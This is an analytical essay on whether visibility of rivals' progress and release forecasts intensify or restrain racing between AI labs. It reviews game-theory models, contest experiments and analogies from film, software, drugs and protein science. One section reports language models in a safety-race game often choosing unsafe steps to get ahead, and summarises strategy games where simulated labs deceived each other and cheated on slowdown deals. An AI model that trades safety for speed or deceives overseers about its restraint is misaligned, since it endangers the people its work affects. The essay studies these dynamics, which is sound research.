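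The governments that would have to agree to a pause may trust each other very little. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the model, a firm that is sure its rival will never stop gains nothing from getting news about that rival faster.

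*Racing to Ruin* is an imperfect fit for AI labs, partly because it assumes that a firm that stops cannot resume, whereas a lab can restart after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. Threats to resume could sustain a longer race or enforce an earlier stop.

The other assumption is that the danger ends when scaling ends. If AI systems remain dangerous after their developers stop improving them, stopping doesn't remove the existing danger, so a firm considers only how much worse the danger would get. It stops when the gain in profit is no more than *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard grows. In the example with a ceiling of 3.47, the gain is 0.8 and that ratio is always below 0.4, so there would be no ceiling.

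### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms can slow down without stopping. Each develops its capabilities at a speed between 0 and 1. As safety research progresses, a safety threshold rises at speed *g*, which is below 1. Disaster is impossible while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once a firm passes it, the hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above it. A firm is racing if it develops at speed 1, and pacing if it keeps to speed *g* so that safety research can keep up.

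Profits have the same form as before, with *a* measuring how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability and *b* how fast it shrinks with its rival's. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual one, which may rise over time. Two firms that start level at the safety threshold face three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
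- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. Each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − *g*, but its rival's progress offsets part of the gain, leaving (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms are better off racing, even counting the risk of disaster.

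The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races no matter what. If this firm slows down, it loses (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth and gains nothing from its rival in return. It would slow down alone only if the hazard were above that level.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.40 per unit of initial profit, while racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. Both firms would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but if each expects the other to race, they race.

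In the paper's illustration, one firm starts slightly ahead, at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the other starts at 0.1. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader then ends up with 0.370 if both pace and 0.340 if both race, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. The leader therefore benefits from slowing down only if the follower will pace after catching up. A lab in this position would learn little from an accurate public estimate of its lead, because its decision depends on what the rival will do once the lead is gone.

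Faster safety research favours pacing. If the hazard above the threshold were constant at 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

States might face the same coordination problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, they both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each may still race for fear that the other will. If they care less about catastrophe and are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, so confident public forecasts of progress could make a pause harder to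 agree on. The model doesn't include monitoring, so it can't show how quickly a state would need to find out that the other had broken an agreement.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

In the version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that is closest to forecasting, a firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag *L*. Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough.

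When the hazard is intermediate, each firm paces until it sees that its rival is not pacing, and then races forever. A firm that cheats can race for a time *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival's response can't take that lead away, so cheating is more attractive when *L* is longer.

With the numbers from the worked case and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth about 0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4*L*), where *L* is the lag, compared with 0.40 for pacing. Cheating is therefore worth less than pacing at a lag of 0.3 (0.382) but more at a lag of 1 (0.410). Labs can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than 0.61. Even with a shorter lag, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

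If *g* is 0.5, a firm that races in secret for six months gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development. That would be a large lead among AI labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. They mention METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI and had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Such access used to be rare. Outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external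 testing* (2026). In September 2026, leading companies promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence.

Labs may also be reluctant to let evaluators publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Pacing requires rivals to know how fast a lab is moving. An evaluator might be able to report that without revealing the lab's methods, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence.

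Complete openness could restrain labs in another way. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, because all of them build on the same findings. Each lab's research also makes every other lab's AI more dangerous, so each lab has to take the added danger into account. The labs then slow to the speed they would have chosen jointly. In the main calibration, this lengthens the period of rapid AI progress from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Several of the inputs, including the 75%, are judgements from another group's scenario. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal, because they come late and labs keep some research private. A release forecast falls even further short, since a rival learns from it that a model is coming but doesn't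 get the research behind the model.

### Warnings that look like tactics

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the firms know how dangerous the technology is. A real lab that discovers a danger has to convince its rivals that the danger is real, and they may suspect that it wants them to slow down so that it can get ahead.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers this problem. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because acting on a warning could make a lab lose its place in the race, labs demand too much evidence before they act, and they don't act together even on compelling warnings. A lab can also undermine trust in any evidence the labs share by disclosing evidence selectively to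 make a warning look more severe.

A rival's warning is less convincing if a lab suspects the rival might give it even without a real danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. Its rival would report a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A warning then raises the lab's estimate to 69%. If the lab suspects that its rival would report a warning half the time even with no danger, the same warning raises the estimate to only 31%.

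In the model, warnings are most credible when rivals are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves, presumably because they would soon catch an exaggeration. This would make labs at a similar level the best placed to warn each other, but a small lead can also matter most to these labs.

Labs might not stop together even if everyone can see the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, and concludes that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it also changed the payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind still earns something, and a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. Which result applies to AI labs depends largely on how much they expect to earn if they come second.

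### Launch forecasts and verified restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms respond to whether a rival has stopped or how far its internal capabilities have advanced. A launch date is weak evidence of either. The launch date of GPT-6 Astra gave no sign of OpenAI's training pause in August, and a lab that is racing may launch nothing for months. If a rival has an 80% chance of launching in January whether or not it has paused its next training run, a correct forecast of a January launch contains no information about the pause. For the same reason, nobody could use the odds on a company's next launch to check a public pledge to delay training its next model, such as Anthropic's.

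Some forecasts could shorten the lag. The most useful would be about how strong an unreleased model is, such as the contract on the score of xAI's next model, or about when a lab will start or resume a large training run. They would help only if they came well before the launch and traders or analysts had some information from inside the lab. A leak about internal test results could also shorten the lag.

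A lab can also reveal its own capabilities. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Rivals learned something about OpenAI's internal capabilities without waiting for a launch. An announcement like this can show that a lab is at least that far along, but labs choose which results to announce, so rivals can't infer from silence that a lab has slowed down.

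The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* see each other's deployed capabilities perfectly, but they have trouble cooperating because they see them late. Rankings of released models don't shorten this lag, however accurate they are, and neither do careful tests of public models, such as those in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

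A prediction market could offer contracts on restraint, such as whether a lab will resume its largest training run before March. Settling the bets would require knowing whether the run had resumed, which would probably take an evaluator inside the lab or an honest announcement from it. Traders might anticipate what the evaluator or the lab reports by a few weeks, but the market couldn't replace that report.

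Forecasts of a pause could also have the two opposing effects that Fudenberg and Koh found for faster news. A lab with little trust in its rival might stop first if it expected the rival to learn of this quickly. But if two labs had agreed to stop on the same day, each would be more tempted to wait if it could soon check a reliable public estimate of whether the other had stopped.

Unlike the signals in both papers, forecasts can be wrong. Suppose two labs each hold back only as long as the other does, and public forecasts have a 10% chance each month of wrongly suggesting that one of them is racing. If the labs start racing at the first such sign, their cooperation has a 28% chance of lasting a year. They could wait for stronger evidence, but that would give a lab that cheated more time to build a lead.

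## Experiments on contests with visible progress

The models assume that competitors work out the best response to whatever they learn about each other. Experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter controls what each player sees. Most of these experiments measure how hard people work, which corresponds to development speed, and one measures how much safety they give up. None lets players choose when to launch a finished product.

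### Patent races in the laboratory

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, had people play Harris and Vickers' patent race. The theory predicts that leaders will invest more than followers, but the experiment found only limited support for it. Leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Players who were level invested more near the finish, but this may have had nothing to do with being level, because players in general invested more as they progressed.

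Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. These resemble competition between AI labs more than a race for a single patent does. Investment was highest when rivals were close. According to *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, one player tended to become an entrenched leader in three of the four treatments, and people invested too much on average. Players reacted much less than predicted to small rule changes that, in theory, should have decided whether competition lasted. Breitmoser and colleagues could explain the peak in investment by assuming that people make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more money. They did not need to assume that people enjoy beating a rival.

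*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, with exact figures for effort at each position. In the experiment, 94 people competed in pairs in 470 races to collect 16 points of knowledge. In each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and if both invested, each got an extra point. The prize was 20, worth five Canadian dollars. Players could see everything their rival had done so far.

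The theory is a version of the patent race model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in which level players invest most heavily and a player two or more points behind quits. In races that started far from the finish, players invested on average 1.65 when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. In races that started closer to the finish, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Investment peaked when players were level, as predicted, but followers still invested just over half as much as level players. Some of these followers were only one point behind, and the theory doesn't predict that players in that position always quit.

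About 95% of players who started ahead won, and followers gave up more readily with practice. Between the first and second halves of a session, followers' average investment fell from 1.10 to 0.95 when the long races came first, and from 0.97 to 0.59 when the short races came first. Experienced executives might therefore behave more as the theory predicts than students do. However, an AI lab that comes second loses much less than these followers did.

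Kassab and Xie also summarise two earlier experiments. In 2018, Aghion and colleagues found that stronger competition in the product market raised investment by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it for those behind. In 2005, Silipo let players choose between cooperating on research and working alone. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finish. This suggests that labs may find it hard to slow down together late in a race.

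In Kassab and Xie's experiment, every player could see the rival's position. The experiment shows how people respond to being ahead or behind, but not whether they would have worked less without seeing the rival's position. Testing that requires having some players compete without this information.

### What happens when a leaderboard is hidden

The website Kaggle hosts prediction contests, which the team with the most accurate predictions wins. Teams can submit predictions repeatedly, up to a daily limit, and a public leaderboard shows every team's score during the contest. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021) studies how the leaderboard affects these contests.

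Lemus and Marshall used data from 57 contests with an average of 894 teams and an average prize of about $30,000. All the contests had a leaderboard, so they had to estimate what would have happened without one. In their model, a team that has just finished a submission compares the cost of making another with how much it would improve the team's chance of winning. They estimated the costs from the teams' decisions to continue or quit, and then simulated the contests with each team seeing only its own scores.

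According to the model, the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and improved the best score by 1.7%. Nearly all the extra submissions came from the stronger teams. Weaker teams appeared to submit less, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard made the best score worse.

The raw data show the same split. Among weaker teams, the chance that a team's latest submission would be its last was 1.4 percentage points higher when the team was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) further behind the best score. Among the top quarter of teams, it hardly changed. Lemus and Marshall also looked at submissions just after someone made a large improvement on the best score, the closest event in the data to a rival's launch. Submissions by teams that finished in the top ten rose by about 5%, while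 those by other teams fell by about 4%. But a team that keeps submitting has more chances to finish in the top ten, so sorting teams by their final results probably exaggerates the difference.

Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment that didn't depend on their model. They divided 220 students into 44 contests of five and gave half the contests a leaderboard. Each contest lasted ten days, and the winner received a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without. Their best scores were also better, by about 30% of the average best score.

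This fivefold difference overstates the effect of seeing rivals. Students without a leaderboard got no feedback, so they couldn't tell whether their predictions were any good and had little reason to keep improving them. The model's estimate of 21% is a better guide because, in the model, teams always see their own scores.

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which a leaderboard reduced effort. Two players had ten rounds in which they could pay $1 for a random score, and the player with the best score won $10. Each of the 96 students played eight contests in which they saw only their own scores and eight in which they also saw the leading score. The leaderboard reduced the number of scores that pairs bought per contest by 11%, from 8.50 to 7.54. In groups of four competing for $30, with 172 new students,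 the number fell by 21%, from 18.83 to 14.93.

Leaders caused much of this drop. In the sixth round, when the leading score was 15 or lower, leaders bought another score 21% of the time and followers 48%. When it was above 15, leaders bought one 4% of the time and followers 37%.

The last round of the two-player game shows why. The chance that a new score beats a leading score of *s* is exp(−0.125*s*). A follower who cares only about expected winnings should pay $1 for a chance at $10 if that chance is above 10%, which means *s* is below 18.4. The leader gains less from a new score because it already holds the best one, so it should pay only if *s* is below about 6.4. When *s* is between these two values, only the follower should pay. Players who can't see the leading score don't know which of them can safely stop, so both may continue.

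The deadline helps explain why the two studies disagree. Hudja and colleagues calculate that a leaderboard discourages effort in a ten-round contest but encourages it in one long enough for a follower to catch up. In the Kaggle data, leaderboards increased submissions most when each submission was expensive relative to the prize and when strong teams' scores varied a lot, so the lead changed hands often. AI labs have no common deadline, their models are expensive, and the lead changes hands. By analogy, visible progress should make the leading labs work harder, though a lab that expected the race to end soon might behave more like the students.

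*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) used data on 2,775 programmers in 755 contests that assigned competitors at random. Most programmers did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. The experiment varied the number of rivals, not how much programmers could see of them, but it supports the Kaggle finding that the strongest competitors respond differently from the rest. The few leading AI labs are presumably more like the strongest competitors.

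### A race between safe and unsafe steps

More effort doesn't necessarily mean less safety, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a race in which players can give up safety for speed. Two players each run a company developing a technology. Each round, they choose either a safe step, which moves their company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tie.

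The winner of the race could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser couldn't have a setback. Both players could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk throughout.

Taking an unsafe step can raise a player's expected score even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe steps get 59 points each. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins the whole prize and has only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected score of about 99 points. The other player can catch up by taking an unsafe step too. If this continues until both take only unsafe steps, each can expect about 7 points.

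The human players chose unsafe steps 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people are more careful when the maximum risk is 90% than when it is 60%, and found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

In an analysis not planned in advance, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of an unsafe step was an unsafe step by the opponent in the previous round. For a player who was tied with the opponent and had just played safe, it multiplied the odds of an unsafe step by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

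The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe step were about 1.3 times as high for each additional step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. When the player had just taken an unsafe step and the opponent a safe one, the estimated odds were slightly lower for each additional step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, because each move depends on everything that happened before it.

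In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, again with rivals' progress visible. The share of unsafe steps in the first five rounds ranged widely:

| Player | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
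| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Geminis. Similar averages could come from different behaviour. The human games followed eleven common patterns, whereas nearly all of the two Claude models' games followed just two of these, both starting with a safe step by each player.

The models' response to falling behind also depended on how the prompt described their role. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 20% of the time when it was ahead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it took unsafe steps more often when ahead (63%) than when last (50%).

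Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model can therefore recite the rules and still make moves that have little to do with the state of the race, which makes language models in this game poor stand-ins for the people who run AI labs. Pham and colleagues did not run the full test on the seven models above, so the result doesn't show that those models were confused.

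Every player in both studies could see the rival's progress, so neither study can show whether visibility made play less safe. Players who can't see a rival's unsafe step can't copy it, but they might take one anyway because they fear the rival already has. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, visibility can make play more or less safe.

### Strategy games about AI

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams act as governments and technology companies that are all trying to develop powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. The companies usually started to race, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Spying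 was widespread, so teams often had better sources on their rivals than any public estimate.

These games are more realistic than a choice between two buttons, since players can negotiate, lie and make alliances, but they are much weaker evidence. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who did not compare games with more and less information about rivals. The rules also put players into a race from the start, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, which could easily affect both how people play and what facilitators remember. The games are useful for suggesting what might happen, such as secret cheating that ruins a slowdown agreement, but not for estimating how often it would.

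### From contests to labs

Together, the experiments give good evidence that people adjust their effort to their standing. They work hardest when a rival is close, and the strongest competitors are the least likely to be discouraged. It is less clear how far this applies to AI labs.

Most players competed alone for between a few dollars and $50. Kaggle prizes went up to $500,000, but teams there averaged only 1.1 members. Someone competing alone can see a rival's score and change plans the same evening. In a lab, the person who notices a forecast may have no say over the launch date, and safety staff, engineers and investors may want different things.

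Labs can also test a model privately and choose when to announce it, whereas a Kaggle team had to reveal its score to find out how good its predictions were. Lemus and Marshall found no sign that Kaggle teams timed their breakthroughs strategically.

The most important difference is that the players saw actual progress, while a release forecast is a guess about the future. Suppose the leading score is 15 in the last round of Hudja and colleagues' two-player game. A follower has a 15% chance of beating it, so buying another score is worth $1.53 and costs $1. If the leading score were 20, buying would be worth only $0.82, and the follower should stop. Now suppose the score is still 15, but a forecast gives the leader a 50% chance of reaching 20 before the contest ends. Buying is then worth $1.18, so the follower should still buy. The follower should stop only if they put the leader's chance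 of reaching 20 above about 75%. None of these experiments tested whether people treat forecasts this cautiously or react as if the predicted event had already happened.

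## Public schedules and forecasts of rivals in other fields

Film studios, software companies, drug developers and governments have had to plan around what they expected a rival to do next. They had far more at stake than the players in the experiments, and researchers can sometimes compare these expectations with what the rival did.

### Film release dates

Film studios announce their release dates months ahead, where rivals can see them. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, collected the announced dates of 1,897 films that opened across the United States between 1985 and 1999. Studios named a specific date about five months ahead on average, and about six months for their biggest films. More than 60% of the films changed date at least once, and three quarters of the changes were a month or less.

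The release date matters because a film earns almost 40% of its US box-office revenue in its first week. Cinemas also charge about the same for every film, so a studio can't win back an audience by cutting the price. The studio has to choose between a weekend when many people go to the cinema and one when few strong rival films are showing.

In an invented example, 10 million people will go to the cinema on a holiday weekend and 6 million will go two weeks later. If a strong film and a weak one both open on the holiday, they draw 7 million and 3 million. The strong film should stay, since it would draw only 6 million later, and the weak one should move. Two equally strong films would draw 5 million each on the holiday. If one moved, it would draw 6 million and the other would draw 10 million, so each studio would like the other to move. If the holiday audience were 14 million, the two equal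 films would draw 7 million each, and both would stay.

Krider and Weinberg (1998) modelled this kind of game in *Competitive Dynamics and the Introduction of New Products* and compared the model with the summer season of 1990. In their model, at least one film opens at the start of the peak season, and the stronger of two films takes the earlier date. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Film Studios Are Girding for Summer* (1990), studios had changed the dates of about half a dozen major summer films by May 1990. Some of the changes were likely to produce fierce contests, the article said, and others to give a film the weekend almost to itself.

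Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward (2017), in *Strategic Microscheduling of Movies*, tested whether studios change release dates to avoid competition, using 1,653 films from 2006 to 2014. About a quarter of the films moved. A film was 47% more likely to move when the reviews of same-genre films showing on its original date were one standard deviation better. Most moves were to a later date, and some of those were surely production delays. But the link with competition was stronger when Dürr and colleagues excluded postponed films, so the only moves left were to earlier dates.

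A public schedule can make a company launch earlier to avoid a rival. In 2002, Miramax and DreamWorks had both picked Christmas Day to open films starring Leonardo DiCaprio. Miramax waited six months for DreamWorks to move its film, then gave up and opened *Gangs of New York* five days before Christmas.

Dürr and colleagues estimated that moving a release date gained about $6 million per film, or 6.5%. In their sales model, a one standard deviation increase in the quality of competing films reduced a film's earnings by about 5% if those films shared its director and about 9% if they shared its genre. They measured competition by the films actually showing that week, which may differ from the schedule a studio saw when it decided.

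Studios are worse at avoiding each other with their biggest films. An average of 4.5 films opened each week in Dürr and colleagues' data, and fewer weeks had six or more openings than the roughly 30% expected if studios had picked weeks at random. But the hits bunch together on a few holidays. In *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, Einav (2010) found that releases were too clustered around the big holiday weekends and that studios would earn more by moving some of them one or two weeks. In the 2002 version, he estimated that the best possible schedule would raise industry revenue by 14.4%. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that all the studios plan the year together and can spread their films' appeal evenly over any number of weeks.

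The release dates were public, so poor information about rivals can't explain this clustering. Einav attributes it to studios misreading demand. They took high sales on holiday weekends to mean that more people wanted to go to the cinema then, but about half of the seasonal swing in sales came from the better films that studios released at those times. He also told the *New York Times* that studios probably overestimate how well their own films will do against competitors' (Rampell 2013, *Hollywood’s Tanking Business Model*). Launches can therefore cluster even if nobody is racing, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a race from the release dates of AI models.

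Studios also use announcements to keep rivals away from a date. By 2013, according to Rampell, Columbia Pictures had claimed 4 May 2018 for *The Amazing Spider-Man 4*, a film it never made. Such a claim deters rivals only if they expect the studio to stick to it. *The Role of Commitment in the U.S. Movie Industry* (2015), a master's thesis that used Einav's data, found studios reluctant to move an announced date even when moving would benefit them.

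Film releases are a good guide only to how companies time the launch of a finished product. Studios mostly moved release dates by a few weeks, and none of this research measured whether they cut short the work on a film to make a date. A lab also probably loses less revenue than a studio does when it launches in the same week as a rival, because customers keep paying for an AI model for months.

### Software announcements

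Software companies have often announced products long before they had anything to sell, and the industry calls products that arrive very late or never "vaporware". In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that 47% of 123 key software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late, so a rival that planned around the announced dates would often have been wrong by months.

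Lateness alone doesn't show that a company meant to mislead anyone. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects by the consultancy Standish Group, 84% missed their deadline, went over budget or lacked some of the planned features. But companies have a motive for announcing too early. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models products that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Every customer who buys the existing product makes it harder for a new one to replace it. If an announcement persuades customers to wait, the existing product stops gaining users, and the new one may win a market it would otherwise have lost.

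Suppose a business needs a program for the next 24 months. It can buy one now that is worth $10,000 a month, or wait for one worth $13,000 a month that has been announced for release in three months. Buying now is worth $240,000 and waiting is worth $273,000 (21 × $13,000), so the business waits. If it knew that the new program was nine months away, waiting would be worth only $195,000 and it would buy now. The business will wait if it believes the new program is less than about five and a half months away, whether or not the announced date is true.

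This trick should work less well for AI labs. In the example, a customer who can switch easily uses the existing model for three months and then changes to the new one, a plan worth $303,000. The existing supplier loses nothing from the announcement until the new model arrives. Since corporate customers have been avoiding long commitments to any one model, a lab has less to gain from a false date than a software company had in the 1980s.

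Firms can also use announcements to deter rivals from developing competing products. In the model in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established firm may do this by falsely announcing a product. But because each firm in the model has its own private estimate of the market's size, the announcement also suggests to the competitor that the market is worth entering. Similarly, a lab that boasts about an unreleased model may discourage a rival that is far behind, but it also tells the rival that such a model can be built.

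Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 publicly traded firms that missed their announced dates for new products. They found that news of the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. That penalty makes announced dates somewhat more believable, but it may also tempt a company to ship an unfinished product to meet its own public schedule, rather than in response to a rival's.

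### Drug trials

Drug companies have less freedom to mislead their rivals, because US law requires them to enter most of their clinical trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Each entry gives the trial's size, start date and expected completion date. Competitors can use these dates to estimate, often years ahead, when a drug might reach the market.

Companies also have to report results, and they are slower to report bad ones. Before the United States tightened its rules in 2017, companies disclosed results within 24 months for 68% of completed Phase 2 trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug seems to work. Afterwards, the share was 78%. It rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones.

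Because the registry has completion dates, rivals can learn from a trial's missing results. If half of all trials fail, then at the older reporting rates a trial with no published results after 24 months had a 73% chance of being a failure. Outsiders can't make this inference about an AI lab, since they don't know when its training run was due to finish. A public register of large training runs with expected completion dates would let them make it, and rivals would learn much more about a slowdown from the register than from a forecast of the next launch.

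A rival's failure leaves more of the market for a drug company's own drug, but it may also discourage the company by suggesting that the whole approach doesn't work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, compared companies' projects after news of a rival's failure with similar projects where there was no such news, and found that the discouraging effect was stronger. Companies became more than twice as likely to drop their own project when the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology.

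A rival's failure can raise or lower the value of a company's own drug project, depending on whether the two drugs work in the same way. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of success and would earn $1 billion alone, or $500 million if a rival drug also succeeded. If the rival has an independent 30% chance, the project is worth $255 million before costs. If the rival then fails and the drugs work in unrelated ways, the project's value rises to $300 million. But if they work in the same way and the failure lowers the company's own chance to 10%, the project is worth only $100 million, and a company with $150 million still to spend should stop.

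Labs might react to each other in the same way. A lab that learned that a rival's expensive new training method had failed would probably develop its own version more slowly or not at all. Companies that expect rivals to disclose more may even delay their own investments until they see the rivals' results.

Krieger's evidence is about failures that had already happened, so it can't show whether companies hurry when the registry shows a rival close to finishing. Drug companies are also a bad model for safety testing at AI labs, because they can't sell a drug until a regulator accepts the trial results, whereas a lab largely decides for itself how long to test.

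### The rush to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Like AI labs, they set their own standard for when work is finished, and the first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost such a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

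*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how the fear of losing a race affects the quality of the work. In its model, a team with a usable result can publish it or spend longer improving it and risk another team publishing first. The most promising projects attract the most teams, so those teams should hurry most and do the worst work.

Suppose a structure would earn 100 citations if the team published today, and another month of work would add two. If a rival publishes first, the team takes the 21% penalty. The expected loss from waiting is about one citation if the chance of this happening within the month is 5%, and about three if it is 15%. The team should publish once it puts the chance above roughly 9%, because the expected loss is then larger than the two citations it would gain.

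Hill and Stein tested the model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have been adding to since 1971. The archive has objective measures of each structure's quality, such as its level of detail and its fit with the experimental data. They compared these measures with each project's potential, estimated from what scientists could have known before they started. Projects with more potential drew more competition, took less time and produced worse structures. Improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

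Racing seems to explain the lower quality of work on important proteins better than difficulty does. Harder proteins should take longer, but the work on important ones took less time. The pattern was also weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, though difficulty should affect them just as much.

This is the best evidence from any of these fields that competitors give up quality to be first. They did so even though coming second reduced their citations by only about a fifth. A lab could lose more or less than that by coming second, but it might rush even if it wouldn't lose everything.

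The protein teams hurried because a promising protein was likely to attract rivals. They did not need a published estimate of when those rivals would finish, so their hurry is not evidence about the effect of forecasts. AI labs know that a better model is a promising project, so they would have the same reason to hurry without prediction markets or leaks. A forecast could speed labs up or slow them down. In the example, a team that had put the monthly risk at 15% would go back to work if it learned that the risk was 5%.

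### US forecasts of Soviet missiles

Of these cases, the American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which Emery-Xu and colleagues used to illustrate their model, are the closest to a release forecast. The US government had to order its own missiles years before it could find out whether the forecasts were right.

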